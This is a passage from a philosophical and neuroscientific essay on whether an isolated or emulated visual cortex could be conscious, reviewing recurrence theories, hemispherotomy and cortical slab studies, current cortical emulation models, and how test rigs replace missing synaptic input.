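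If so, the extra activity is different from the decision to respond. The monkeys may still have had access, since a cautious monkey might have the information and choose not to act on it. Dehaene takes a similar result from the faint-dot experiment as evidence that activity in the visual areas is not the basis of experience. The two sides disagree about what the animal experienced on the trials without a response.

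Block finds evidence of the same caution in people. In one type of experiment, researchers flash the word "reason" for 50 milliseconds, hide it with a mask, and ask the person to complete "rea" with any ending except "-son". People choose "-son" more often than chance, as if they hadn't seen the word. But they avoided it more successfully when Visser and Merikle gave them 15 dollars and took away a dollar for each mistake. Block thinks they had a weak experience of the word, which helped them avoid the ending but didn't make them believe they had seen anything. Visser and Merikle instead attribute the improvement to greater attention. Even on Block's interpretation, the word influenced people's answers, so they had some access to it.

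In *Response to comment on 'Criterion placement threatens the construct validity'* (2025), Fahrenfort and colleagues defend their finding that shifts in how cautiously people report what they see can influence neural measures of consciousness, even when the shifts aren't perceptual. Researchers who compare "seen" trials with "unseen" ones may therefore be measuring willingness to say "seen" as well as experience.

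In Fahrenfort's 2017 study of illusory surfaces, a mask disrupted the signal for the surface, but the attentional blink didn't. Fahrenfort could still read the contrast of the notched shapes from the visual cortex in both conditions. Feedforward processing can register contrast, so the mask seems to have spared the feedforward sweep and interfered with recurrence.

The study is good evidence that the brain can assemble a surface without much attention. It is harder to say whether people experience the surface. In another study of the attentional blink, which Block describes, Dehaene and colleagues asked people to rate how visible the second of two targets was on a continuous scale. When the targets were 260 milliseconds apart, people nearly always rated the second as either fully seen or totally unseen. If we believe the "unseen" ratings, the visual cortex can assemble a surface without any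 experience of it. Lamme would say that people experienced the surface but couldn't access it.

The best-known experiments on this question test how much people retain from a briefly shown picture. In a version by Annelinde Vandenbroucke and colleagues, which Phillips examines in detail, people saw an array of rectangles at different slants for 250 milliseconds. The screen then went blank, and a second later a cue marked where one rectangle had been. When the array returned, people had to say whether that rectangle's slant had changed, as it had on half the trials. Their accuracy implied that they had retained about ten rectangles, or just under six if the cue appeared only after the second array.

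Information about many rectangles must have survived until the cue arrived, since people didn't know in advance which one they would need. Lamme argues that they consciously saw the first array in detail, and that the second array overwrites it unless the cue comes early. Cohen and Dennett think the extra information was unconscious until the cue directed attention to it. Phillips suggests that it might never have become conscious. A rectangle with a new slant might have looked unfamiliar because it didn't match an unconscious trace of the old one.

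Two further results seem to favour Lamme. In a version with pictures of familiar objects, people who noticed a change could pick out the original object from four options more often than chance. Phillips replies that unconscious exposure could have made that object seem more familiar than the others. Vandenbroucke and colleagues found that people's confidence tracked their accuracy about as well with the early cue as with the late one. But they measured confidence only in judgements about the cued rectangle, after the cue had made it available. Nobody knows whether people would have had equally good insight into the uncued rectangles.

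The early cue resembles connecting a reporting system to an emulated visual cortex a second after showing it a picture. In both cases, a later report would show that the information had survived, but not whether there had been an experience before the cue or the connection.

### Evidence against experience without access

Cohen and Dennett point to experiments in which people overestimate how much they see. When researchers secretly replaced some letters in a briefly shown array with invented characters, people still said they saw only letters. In an experiment by Ward and colleagues, people judged how varied the colours of a group of letters were, but didn't notice when the colours were shuffled among the letters. Perhaps they had a general impression of many colours without experiencing the colour of each letter.

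Phillips thinks these results leave the puzzle unsolved too. To notice a shuffle, people must remember the earlier colours well enough to compare them with the new ones, and both sides agree that people don't remember them that well. They might have experienced each colour and immediately forgotten it. The same ambiguity affects an experiment by Sergent and colleagues, in which a cue up to 400 milliseconds after a faint image made people more likely to say they had seen the image. Sergent's group concluded that the cue triggered the experience, but it might instead have preserved the memory of an experience that had already happened.

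Evidence that loops occur without experience is more threatening to Lamme's theory. Tsuchiya and van Boxtel (2010), in *Is recurrent processing necessary and/or sufficient for consciousness?*, agree with him that attention and consciousness are independent, but doubt his claim about recurrence. They cite studies of perceptual suppression, in which a person or animal stops seeing an image that is still in front of them. These studies found recurrent processing of the unseen objects in the visual cortex. They also suspect that the feedforward sweep alone can produce an experience of the gist of a scene, in which case recurrence wouldn't be necessary either.

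Lamme accepts that recurrence without experience would refute his theory, but only once researchers have ruled out failures of attention, memory or report. This condition is reasonable, since otherwise every unreported experience would count against him, but it makes the theory hard to refute. He concedes that some loops continue in deeply unconscious people and that the spinal cord contains loops too, so he needs to specify which kinds of recurrence matter. Otherwise, he can explain away the suppression results by saying that the loops were the wrong kind. That reply would also weaken the case that the emulation has experiences, because its loops might be the wrong kind too.

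Block proposed a study whose result both sides could claim. After damage to the right parietal lobe, some patients don't report an object on the left if another appears on the right. In one such patient, the fusiform face area responded to an unreported face almost as strongly as to a reported one. Block suggested checking whether this activity included loops with V1. If it did, he would take it as evidence that these loops underlie the experience of a face, even though the patient denied seeing one. Someone who trusted the patient's denial would call the same activity recurrence without experience.

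### Recent evidence about the prefrontal cortex

If visual experience didn't need the prefrontal cortex, activity there might disappear when people saw something but had no reason to report it. Frässle and colleagues tested this with binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different image and the person's experience switches between them. The researchers could detect the switches from eye movements and pupil size, so people didn't have to report them. In Phillips's simplified summary, frontal areas showed extra activity only when people reported the switches, while occipital and parietal areas showed it whether or not they did.

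But Frässle's group was looking for the areas that cause the switches, and subtracted the activity produced when the images themselves changed. The subtraction would have removed any frontal activity that every visual experience requires. Even if frontal activity were the same whatever a person saw, it could still be part of the total neural basis of seeing.

Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues, in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness* (2025), review more recent studies of this kind. Removing the need to report usually reduces prefrontal activity substantially and leaves sensory activity much the same. But most of the studies still link some prefrontal areas, such as the inferior frontal cortex, to conscious vision. Mudrik and colleagues conclude that this evidence challenges the claim that sensory processing is sufficient for experience.

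Block offers another explanation in *Finessing the Bored Monkey Problem*. A monkey or person with nothing to do except watch a screen may start thinking about the images, and the resulting prefrontal activity would reflect these thoughts instead of the experience. This could account for many of the results, although it would be hard to rule out thoughts completely in an awake subject.

The Cogitate collaboration tested global workspace theory against integrated information theory, which locates visual experience mainly in the back of the cortex. Supporters of each theory helped design experiments that could count against either. Block recounts in *What does decoding from the PFC reveal about consciousness?* (2024) that the researchers could tell from prefrontal activity whether someone was looking at a face or a letter, but not which way the face was turned. The prefrontal response also lasted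 only a few hundred milliseconds, although people looked at some images for up to 1.5 seconds.

People seem to experience a face and the direction it is facing for as long as they look at it, so these results are hard to reconcile with the view that the prefrontal cortex holds a copy of everything in experience. The timing results partly fit both theories. Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues report that activity in sensory areas lasted as long as the image, as integrated information theory predicts. They also report brief bursts in frontal and parietal areas, which fit the idea that the workspace updates when something changes. But the bursts occurred mostly when an image appeared and less often when it disappeared.

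Workspace theory doesn't require the prefrontal cortex to hold a copy of an experience's details. Block points out that the prefrontal cortex could instead contain pointers, which, like file addresses, would let other systems find the details in the visual cortex. A pointer to a face wouldn't need to contain the face's orientation. The Cogitate results are therefore much better evidence about where the brain stores the details of an experience than about whether the visual cortex could have an experience on its own, since everyone in the study had a connected prefrontal cortex.

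Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues propose a compromise that would rule out experience in an isolated emulation. They think sensory processing gives information a form that could be experienced, but that the information becomes conscious only if other systems can access it and it can at least slightly influence thought or behaviour. Their proposal fits the evidence that both sensory and prefrontal areas are active during conscious vision. But that evidence comes from brains in which the areas are connected, so it doesn't show what disconnecting them would do.

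### What rival theories say about isolated living cortex

Proponents of the theories disagree about whether a normal person consciously sees an object they fail to notice because their attention is elsewhere. In the debate published by Mudrik and colleagues, Lamme thinks the person does, while Dehaene and Fleming think the person does not. Melanie Boly, who defends integrated information theory, thinks the person might experience some simple features without recognising the object. They disagree in a similar way about a living visual cortex with no connection to the rest of the brain.

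According to global workspace theory, the isolated cortex would be unconscious because its neurons couldn't communicate with the workspace. Stronger or longer-lasting loops wouldn't make it conscious. But Dehaene thinks a workspace could exist in something very unlike a human brain. He suggests a phone would be conscious if its apps could exchange information flexibly to achieve a goal. One might then ask whether 30 or 40 visual areas could form a small workspace of their own. They exchange information but mostly use it for vision, and an isolated cortex has no memory, planning or action systems to share it with.

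Higher-order theories also imply that the cortex would be unconscious, unless part of it monitored its visual states. Some defenders of these theories think the monitor represents everything the person experiences. Others, including Fleming, think it only estimates whether a visual signal is reliable. This monitoring can be automatic and doesn't require a conscious thought such as "I am seeing red".

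Higher-order theorists usually place the monitor in the prefrontal cortex, but Fleming says the computation matters, not the location. If part of the visual cortex turned out to track the reliability of signals in other parts, his theory might allow an isolated visual cortex to have experiences. But his experiments suggest that the medial prefrontal cortex does this tracking, and the isolated tissue would lack that region.

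Integrated information theory is much more favourable to this possibility. It identifies an experience with the way the parts of a system affect one another, if they form a unified whole. The system doesn't need to report anything or perform any other function. Boly says that the back of the cortex is well suited to experience because its neurons form layered grids with dense connections. The cerebellum consists of many small systems, each with very little integrated information. An isolated visual cortex could therefore be conscious if its connections still worked much as they do in an awake brain. In deep sleep, a pulse of stimulation produces a short, local response instead of the complex activity seen in wakefulness. Boly takes this as a sign that the cortex has broken up into many small systems, and isolated tissue in such a state would lose its rich experience too.

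Under integrated information theory, an awake-like visual cortex could have experience even if it received no images and most of its neurons were silent. On this theory, experience depends on how the neurons would affect one another if they fired, so even inactive neurons can contribute. Lamme's theory, by contrast, requires signals to travel back and forth, and a silent cortex has none. But Boly's favourable conclusion applies only to the living tissue, since integrated information theorists deny that emulating it on an ordinary computer would reproduce the experience.

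## What happens in real cortex cut off from the rest of the brain

Premise 2 is that local recurrence can occur in sensory cortex when the rest of the brain is absent. An ideal test would cut a monkey's visual cortex off from everything except signals from its eyes, then show the monkey a textured square and check whether V1 neurons still fired more strongly to the square than to its background. The existing evidence is less direct. Surgeons and experimenters have isolated pieces of cortex, from thin slices to whole hemispheres, mostly for other purposes, and recorded the remaining activity.

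### Monkeys without most of their non-visual cortex

In the 1980s, Richard Nakamura and Mortimer Mishkin removed the frontal, parietal and superior temporal cortex from the left hemisphere of monkeys. They spared most of the visual areas on that side, from V1 up to the inferior temporal cortex. They also prevented the right hemisphere from seeing. They cut the right optic tract, so that hemisphere received no signals from the eyes, and they cut the connections between the hemispheres, so the left couldn't pass visual signals to the right.

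The monkeys then behaved as if they were blind. Nakamura and Mishkin concluded that the visual cortex can influence behaviour only with the help of non-visual cortex, but they put "blindness" in quotation marks. Block explains that they used the word as shorthand for a failure to respond to visual stimuli, and that they warned readers not to infer a complete lack of visual sensation. The operation had removed areas that normally turn sight into action, so the monkeys might have been unresponsive even if they still had visual sensations.

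The monkey's behaviour is even harder to interpret because the right hemisphere received no visual signals but kept its frontal and parietal cortex, and could presumably control much of the body. A monkey guided by that hemisphere would act as if blind, whatever was happening in the left one.

In some monkeys, Nakamura and Mishkin left intact the damaged hemisphere's limbic system, a group of structures involved in emotion. These monkeys moved their eyes and heads as if they were exploring their surroundings visually, whereas monkeys without V1 stare fixedly. This suggests that the spared visual cortex was still doing something useful. But the limbic system also gave it an outlet, so a workspace theorist could say that these monkeys had regained a little access. We can't tell from this result whether the other monkeys, which had no such outlet, had visual experiences.

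Nakamura and colleagues later recorded from single V1 neurons in the "blind" monkeys and compared them with neurons in seeing monkeys. The responses were similar, apart from changes they attributed to partial damage to the pathway from the thalamus. They concluded that V1 was working and that it doesn't need feedback from the removed areas to process visual information.

This is encouraging for premise 2. Most of the visual areas survived, so signals could still travel back and forth between them. But the recordings date from 1986, nine years before Lamme reported his figure-ground experiments, and they don't show that feedback from higher visual areas was still changing activity in V1. The feedforward sweep alone could have produced normal-looking responses. The monkeys also kept their thalamus and brainstem, so their visual cortex still received arousing signals even though it had lost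 most of the cortex it was connected to.

### Slabs and slices of cortex

To find out what cortex does without the thalamus and brainstem, researchers have to cut it off from below as well. Bayne and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Igor Timofeev and colleagues did this in anaesthetised cats. Timofeev's team slid a curved knife under the surface of the cortex and turned it, severing the connections beneath and around a slab about 10 millimetres long and 6 wide. The membrane over the slab was left almost entirely intact, and the slab stayed alive in the cat's head with no neural connection to anything else. The slab was in the association cortex of the parietal lobe, not in the visual areas.

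These small slabs were silent most of the time. In 23 of 29 cats, the slab produced a burst of activity two to six times a minute. A burst usually lasted between half a second and three seconds, and the neurons never fired between bursts. The other six slabs had no spontaneous bursts, though a weak electrical pulse could trigger a burst in four of them.

In another six cats, the team isolated a whole gyrus, one of the folds of the cortex, measuring 30 by 20 millimetres. It produced a regular slow oscillation at close to the normal frequency, just under one cycle a second. Neurons across the tissue fired together and then fell silent together, as they do in the intact brain during dreamless sleep.

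Timofeev's team used a computer model to explain why the size of the isolated tissue matters. Even when no neurons are firing, synapses release tiny amounts of neurotransmitter at random. Occasionally, enough of these releases coincide at one neuron to make it fire. That neuron excites its neighbours, and this burst of activity spreads through the tissue until the synapses weaken and the neurons become harder to excite. Any neuron can start a burst, so bursts become more frequent and more regular as the number of neurons increases. The team estimated that a small slab contained about 10 million neurons and the gyrus about 100 million. For the small slab, the model predicted a burst every 24 seconds on average, within the range the team observed.

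During the bursts, neurons keep one another active by exchanging signals, which is a form of recurrence. The bursts also last much longer than the visual cortex needs to pick out a textured square. So isolated cortex can sustain recurrent loops, at least briefly. But these loops carry a wave of excitation across the tissue instead of combining the features of an image. Lamme could class them with the loops that continue in deeply unconscious people.

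Visual cortex behaves much like the parietal tissue. *Modulation of intercolumnar synchronization by endogenous electric fields in cerebral cortex* describes recordings from 69 slices of visual cortex, which oscillated spontaneously about once every four seconds. Cutting through a slice made its two halves independent, and they could then develop different rhythms.

The cortex can produce the slow oscillation without the thalamus. *The Slow Oscillation in Cortical and Thalamic Networks* reviews experiments in which the oscillation persisted after damage to the thalamus and to the connections between the hemispheres. When researchers inactivated part of the thalamus in cats, the slow oscillation in the affected cortex nearly disappeared, but it began to return after 12 hours and had almost recovered after 30. It persisted for weeks in isolated slabs of cortex. Faster activity, which is more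 typical of the waking cortex, did not recover in the same way.

Isolated tissue can also become epileptic. *Age dependency of trauma-induced neocortical epileptogenesis* describes experiments in which researchers cut many of the connections beneath an area of cat cortex. Within a few hours, slow waves had fully or partly recovered in 30 percent of the cats. In the other 70 percent, the slow activity periodically turned into seizure-like discharges. Seizures involve many signals travelling back and forth, so the amount of recurrence is a poor guide to whether cortex is working as it does when an animal sees.

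Anaesthesia makes the slab experiments harder to interpret. The drugs Timofeev's team used also produce a slow oscillation in intact cortex, and they would have reached the slab through its blood supply, so the slab's slow rhythm might have been partly an effect of the drugs. Recordings from isolated cortex in awake people avoid this problem.

### Isolated hemispheres in awake children

Surgeons sometimes treat severe childhood epilepsy with a hemispherotomy, in which they cut the connections between a diseased hemisphere, or a large part of it, and the brainstem, the thalamus and the other hemisphere. They leave the isolated tissue in the skull with its blood supply because this causes fewer complications than removing it. The seizures can no longer spread, and most of the child's abilities now depend on the other hemisphere. The child is clearly conscious and can describe their experiences,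 but can't tell anyone whether the isolated hemisphere has its own.

Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, including Bayne, Seth and Massimini, studied ten children who had undergone this kind of operation (*Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, 2025). Surgeons had disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven children, and the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes on one side in the other three. The researchers compared scalp recordings of the brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG) from up to a year before surgery with recordings from 7 to 35 months after it. The children were awake for every recording, and the researchers discarded stretches that contained epileptic discharges.

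They measured the strength of slow waves, between 0.5 and 2 cycles a second, and the spectral exponent, which describes how steeply the strength of the EEG falls from low frequencies to high ones. The fall is steeper in deep sleep and under most general anaesthetics than in wakefulness. The exponent is useful here because it doesn't simply track responsiveness. It also indicates consciousness in people who are dreaming under the anaesthetic ketamine or have locked-in syndrome.

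After surgery, slow waves became stronger and the spectral exponent became steeper in the isolated cortex of all ten children. Neither measure changed significantly in the connected hemisphere. The researchers then compared the children with 44 healthy children recorded awake and asleep. The connected hemisphere matched wakefulness, while the isolated cortex fell between the two deepest stages of non-REM sleep. In nine of the ten children, the isolated cortex's exponent was outside the waking range.

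In the three children with partial disconnections, the isolated tissue included the visual areas on one side but no frontal lobe. Their EEG changed in much the same way as that of the other seven children. This tissue is probably the closest living equivalent to an isolated visual cortex, though no images could reach it because the operation had also cut the pathway from the eyes.

Colombo and colleagues give a reason to think slow waves interfere with recurrence. Electrodes inside the brains of people and animals show that slow waves reflect periods when cortical neurons stop firing, which prevents them from taking part in complex exchanges. This counts against experience in the isolated hemispheres even if Lamme's theory is right.

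They call their conclusion provisional and say the pattern is consistent with absent or reduced awareness. This caution is justified because deep sleep is an imperfect example of unconsciousness. Colombo and colleagues cite three studies in which researchers repeatedly woke people from non-REM sleep. Depending on the study, people reported no experience after 22 to 50 percent of awakenings and a dream after 12 to 45 percent. After the rest, they thought they had been dreaming but couldn't recall any content. In a recent survey, people reported no experience after about 70 percent of awakenings from the deepest stage. Some people with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, also have very strong slow waves while awake and conscious.

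The details of the waves make experience in the isolated cortex somewhat less likely. Sleep researchers distinguish large, steep slow waves, which arousing signals from below the cortex seem to trigger, from smaller, shallower ones that arise within the cortex. People are more likely to report dreams after the large waves and no experience after the small ones. The waves after hemispherotomy were smaller and longer than those in normal sleep and occurred without sleep spindles, short bursts of faster activity that depend on the thalamus, so they look more like the kind associated with no experience. However, Colombo and colleagues had only 19 electrodes for each child and want to confirm this with more.

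Scalp recordings could also miss small regions with different activity. In some sleep disorders, electrodes inside the brain have detected patches of waking activity that were almost undetectable from the scalp. The isolated tissue was also abnormal before surgery. Its activity was already slower than that of the other hemisphere, perhaps because of the epilepsy or malformed cortex. But the change after surgery was much larger than this difference, so disease alone is unlikely to explain it.

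### Brain scans of isolated hemispheres

Functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, seems at first to give a more favourable picture. In *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026) scanned 26 people after hemispherotomy and 24 healthy people to look for the default-mode network, a group of areas that become active together when people daydream or remember. Most of the isolated hemispheres were too damaged in the relevant areas, which left eight to analyse. In these, activity in parts of the network still rose and fell together as it does in healthy people. However, some other areas, which normally become less active as the network becomes more active, did so less strongly.

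Bauer and colleagues regard the network as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness, so they conclude that the isolated hemispheres meet one requirement for it. Colombo and colleagues point out that the network also persists in deep sleep, under general anaesthesia and sometimes in coma. Its presence therefore doesn't show whether a hemisphere is daydreaming or deeply asleep.

The scans provide even less evidence about local recurrence. Bauer and colleagues analysed fluctuations that took at least 12 seconds to complete a cycle, whereas Lamme's loops form within a fifth of a second. Activity in two areas could rise and fall together this slowly even if the areas weren't exchanging signals quickly enough to separate a figure from its background.

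Shared blood vessels can also make areas appear connected when they are not. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues, 2020) describes two children whose isolated hemispheres kept their networks despite low blood flow. In one child, activity in the isolated cortex correlated with activity in the cerebellum on the same side. The researchers attributed this to the blood vessels rather than to neural signals.

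Blauwblomme and colleagues also used a program trained to distinguish patients in a minimally conscious state, who show some signs of awareness, from vegetative patients, who show none. It rated the healthy hemisphere as more likely to be minimally conscious than the isolated one. That is the expected direction, but the program had only these two categories. One of the children attended an ordinary high school and spoke three languages, so "minimally conscious" was clearly the wrong description of his healthy hemisphere. Because the program can't identify full consciousness in the healthy hemisphere, it isn't a reliable way to measure reduced consciousness in the isolated one.

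### Perfused brains and vegetative patients

A whole brain outside the body would also be isolated, but its cortex would still have a thalamus and a brainstem. Bayne and colleagues describe an experiment by Vrselja and colleagues, who removed pigs' brains up to four hours after death and connected them to a system that pumped in fluid carrying oxygen and nutrients. For several hours, blood vessels and cells regained some of their functions, and synapses were spontaneously active. The EEG remained flat, possibly because the fluid contained a substance that suppresses neural activity, so the experiment doesn't show whether coordinated activity could have returned.

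Earlier experiments on isolated guinea pig brains used no such substance. Researchers kept the brains cold and supplied them with fluid, and electrical signals still passed through chains of several neurons. Synapses could also change strength in response to activity. These results show that circuits can keep working outside the body, but they don't demonstrate recurrent processing, because signals can pass along a chain without returning to where they started. A better test of premise 2 would be to warm the brain, stimulate its optic nerves and look for late changes in V1's responses.

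Vegetative patients raise a similar problem, although their cortex has not been surgically isolated. Their eyes are open at times, but they show no behavioural signs of awareness. In some of them, a sound or a touch activates the primary sensory cortex but not the wider network of areas that responds in healthy people. The feedforward sweep evidently reaches the cortex, but it is harder to tell whether recurrence follows, because the scans that revealed this pattern are too slow to separate the first response from signals that return a tenth of a second later.

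So the scans don't show whether these patients meet Lamme's condition for experience, and the diagnosis doesn't settle whether they are conscious. Bayne and colleagues cite evidence that roughly 15 percent of vegetative patients can change their brain activity when asked to, and so are probably conscious. Others may fail this test because their injuries affect attention or understanding, not because they have no experiences.

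### The perturbational complexity index

A more direct way to examine an unresponsive brain is to stimulate it and measure how the activity spreads. The perturbational complexity index does this without requiring the person to understand or do anything. Researchers calculate it in five steps:

1. They hold a magnetic coil against the head and deliver a brief pulse, which makes neurons in one patch of cortex fire.
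2. They record the EEG for the next few hundred milliseconds. They repeat this many times and average the recordings, so that activity unrelated to the pulse largely cancels out.
3. They estimate where in the cortex the averaged response came from. For each place and moment, they write 1 if the activity was clearly stronger than before the pulse and 0 if it was not.
4. They measure how much a computer can compress the resulting grid of ones and zeros. A repetitive grid compresses well, while a varied one does not.
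5. They adjust the result for the proportion of ones and zeros, so that a grid doesn't score higher merely because it contains more activity.

The index is low when the response stays near the coil, so that most of the grid contains zeros, or when it spreads across the cortex in the same form everywhere, so that the grid is repetitive. A high value requires the pulse to affect many areas in different ways. The index is usually high in people who are awake and low in deep sleep and under most anaesthetics. It is also high during vivid dreams, even though the dreamer is unresponsive.

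Researchers validated the index on people who could say whether they were conscious, either at the time or after waking up. They then chose a cutoff that separated the conscious cases from the unconscious ones. This works for a temporary disconnection such as a dream, because the person can describe it later. A hemisphere disconnected by surgery can never describe anything, so nobody can validate the index on it this way.

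Suppose an isolated hemisphere scored well above the cutoff. To confirm that the score indicated consciousness, researchers would need other evidence that the hemisphere was conscious. Treating the score itself as proof that the index works on isolated cortex would be circular. Researchers could use the spectral exponent, but it too was validated on people who could report their experiences. If the two measures agreed, this would show only that the hemisphere resembled a conscious brain in two respects.

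The validation also has the same limit as the experiments on whole brains, because everyone who reported an experience had access to it. A more practical difficulty is that an isolated visual cortex has fewer places for a response to spread than a whole brain, so a cutoff derived from whole brains might not apply to it.

The index would still be useful for testing premise 2, which is about loops rather than experience. If a pulse to isolated cortex produced a long and varied response, signals would probably have travelled between several areas and affected one another. That would be evidence of recurrence whether or not there was any experience, so even someone who rejects Lamme's theory could accept it. Colombo and colleagues suggest that future studies stimulate isolated hemispheres in this way, since the method can detect signs of consciousness even when strong slow waves are present.

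### Do the slow waves show unconsciousness or missing input?

The slow waves in isolated cortex could mean that cortex needs the rest of the brain to support any experience, or only that the operation removed the signals that normally keep cortex awake. Comparing what each piece of tissue lost helps distinguish these possibilities.

| Tissue | Input from thalamus and brainstem | Cortical connections lost | Activity afterwards |
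|---|---|---|---|
| V1 in Nakamura and Mishkin's monkeys | Mostly intact | Most non-visual cortex on the same side, and the other hemisphere | Responses similar to those of seeing monkeys |
| Connected hemisphere after hemispherotomy | Intact | The isolated cortex on the other side | Waking EEG |
| Isolated hemisphere after hemispherotomy | Severed | The other hemisphere | Slow waves like those of deep sleep |
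| Large piece of cat cortex (30 by 20 mm) | Severed | All surrounding cortex | Slow oscillation |
| Small slab of cat cortex (10 by 6 mm) | Severed | All surrounding cortex | Short bursts between long silences |

Cortex shows slow activity when it loses input from the thalamus and brainstem, not when it loses its connections to other cortex. The clearest comparison is between the two hemispheres of the same child, because both lost their connections to each other but only one lost its thalamus and brainstem. Split-brain patients fit the pattern too. *Integrity of Corpus Callosum Is Essential for the Cross-Hemispheric Propagation* reports that cutting the connections between the hemispheres is not enough to let one sleep while the other stays awake. The last two rows show that size also matters, but it seems to affect how often the tissue becomes active, and even the large piece showed no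 sign of waking up.

Isolated neurons also keep some of the abilities they need for waking activity. In Timofeev's slabs, the neurons' membrane voltage averaged about −70 millivolts, compared with −62 in intact cortex, which made them harder to excite. About 39 percent of the neurons tended to fire in rapid bursts, roughly twice the usual proportion. When the researchers made one of these neurons more excitable with a small current, it switched to firing regular single spikes. Arousing signals from the brainstem have the same effect in an intact brain.

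Chemicals can produce a similar change in a dish. *In vitro Cortical Network Firing is Homeostatically Regulated* describes experiments that exposed cultured cortical neurons to a mixture of the neuromodulators that the brain releases during wakefulness. Slow oscillations reappeared as the neurons recovered, and were more synchronised than before. Stronger stimulation led to larger changes, much as a longer period awake leads to deeper sleep. So neurons that have never been part of a waking brain can leave the slow rhythm when given the right chemicals. But these cultures don't have the layers and separate areas of a visual cortex, so they can't show whether the loops that group lines into a square would return.

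Bayne and colleagues suggested that artificial stimulation, or gradual adjustments by its own neurons, might make isolated cortex excitable enough again. The children's recordings make recovery through gradual adjustments less likely, because the slow waves persisted in some cases almost three years after surgery. No one has tested stimulation in an isolated human hemisphere. If it restored waking activity, the missing input would be at least a causal enabling condition, and it might also be part of the basis of experience.

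The slow waves are therefore fairly good evidence that an isolated hemisphere, left to itself, has little or no experience, but only weak evidence that isolation alone prevents experience, because every piece of cortex with slow waves had also lost its arousing input. Premise 2 is plausible if something replaces that input. Without a replacement, the living tissue supports only brief or interrupted recurrence, and nobody has shown that this recurrence can organise a visual scene.

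## Which emulated visual cortices would meet the theory's conditions

No one has yet kept isolated cortex awake, although surgeons can keep it alive. An emulation's builders have more control because they decide what input each model neuron receives. Their model could still fail to meet Lamme's condition, either because its signals never travel back and forth or because a computer's version of that exchange isn't enough for experience.

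### Cortical models that researchers run now

The table compares four models of rodent cortex. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes three of them. The details of the fourth, a model of the whole mouse cortex, come from the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations is changing how we study the brain* (2025) and from comments that one of its builders sent to GeekWire (2025).

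| Model | Size | Level of detail | Input | Feedback between areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse V1 | About 52,000 detailed neurons and 179,000 simpler ones | Individual neurons and their spikes | Films, through a simulated thalamus | Missing at first, added in a later version |
| Rat touch cortex | 4.2 million neurons, 14.2 billion synapses | Branched neurons with ion channels | Simulated whisker movements and noise | Computed between nearby regions, missing from distant ones |
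| Whole mouse cortex | About 9 million neurons, 26 billion synapses | Branched neurons, each with hundreds of compartments | No detailed sensory input | Computed, across 86 connected regions |
| Mouse "digital twin" | Predicts responses like those of about 67,000 recorded neurons | No model of how individual cells work | Films, pupil position and running speed | No separate areas, but loops inside the network |

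Yazan Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute in Seattle published the V1 model in 2020. Its detailed neurons fill a column of cortex 0.8 millimetres across. Around the column are point neurons, which have no branches and just add up their inputs. They keep the column from behaving as if the cortex ended at its edge. A set of filters imitates the thalamus by converting any film into spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send one another. The team adjusted the connections in each layer until the model neurons fired like those in living mice, then compared the model's responses to drifting stripes with responses recorded in mice.

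In 2023, Rimehaug and colleagues found that the pattern of electrical currents in this model didn't match recordings from mice. They improved the match by changing the strength of some connections and adding feedback. But the model still covered only V1, so the feedback had to come from outside the model rather than from simulated higher areas responding to V1's output.

The model of the whole mouse cortex is the only one in the table in which distant areas exchange signals. Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues ran it on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. The model includes the frontal cortex, so it isn't an isolated emulation. But it has no brainstem, so in this respect it is more like a cortex that surgeons have cut off from below than a whole brain. Anton Arkhipov, one of its builders, told GeekWire that it also lacks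 neuromodulators and plasticity, the ability of connections to change. He warned that running a model of this size "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate".

The Allen Institute shows the Fugaku model in a resting state. The model's visual areas can exchange signals, but they receive no image to organise. Researchers could turn the model into an isolated emulation by keeping only its visual areas and attaching something like the V1 model's thalamic filters.

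These models get most of their wiring from averages and rules. The MICrONS consortium has mapped the actual wiring in a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex that includes several visual areas. Its researchers first recorded about 75,000 neurons in the awake mouse over six days, then imaged the tissue with electron microscopes. The volume contains about 120,000 neurons, and software has found 523 million synapses between them. By January 2025, people had checked and corrected just over 1,700 axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output. An emulation based on this map could copy individual feedback connections, but every axon that leaves the cube would end at its surface.

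Eric Wang and colleagues took almost the opposite approach with their digital twin. They trained an artificial neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching natural films. One part of the network estimates what reaches the retina, and another tracks the mouse's behaviour. A recurrent core combines these, and a final part uses the core's activity to predict each recorded neuron's response. The core's units don't stand for particular neurons. Wang's team could keep the same core for several mice and retrain only the parts around it.

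Models of the human brain are now far larger. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The team derived the wiring from magnetic resonance imaging, including a type that traces bundles of nerve fibres from the movement of water. These scans show roughly which regions connect, but not which neurons do, so they can't show, for example, that V1's horizontal connections tend to link neurons with similar slant preferences. A model with as many neurons as a human brain might therefore be worse at picking out Lamme's textured square than a small, carefully wired model of a few visual areas.

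Zanichelli and colleagues scored existing models on ten dimensions and found that none did well on all of them. So none is a faithful emulation of a visual cortex, though several contain parts that such an emulation would need.

### How a test rig replaces the missing brain

Cutting a region out of a brain severs all the synapses that bring signals from elsewhere. The builders of the rat model, part of the Blue Brain Project, replaced the missing excitatory input with noise delivered to each neuron's cell body.

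Suppose a model neuron has lost 1,000 synapses, and the neurons on the other side of them each fired 5 times a second. Each spike raised the model neuron's voltage by 0.1 millivolts (mV). The voltage then leaked away with a time constant of 20 milliseconds, meaning that about 37 percent of the rise was left after that time. On average, the lost synapses raised the voltage by:

1,000 × 5 per second × 0.1 mV × 0.02 seconds = 10 mV

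The spikes didn't arrive evenly, so the voltage also fluctuated around this average. If the spikes were random and independent and each acted instantly, the variance of the voltage was:

1,000 × 5 per second × (0.1 mV)² × 0.01 seconds = 0.5 mV²

This formula uses half the time constant because the square of a decaying voltage shrinks twice as fast as the voltage. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, or about 0.7 mV.

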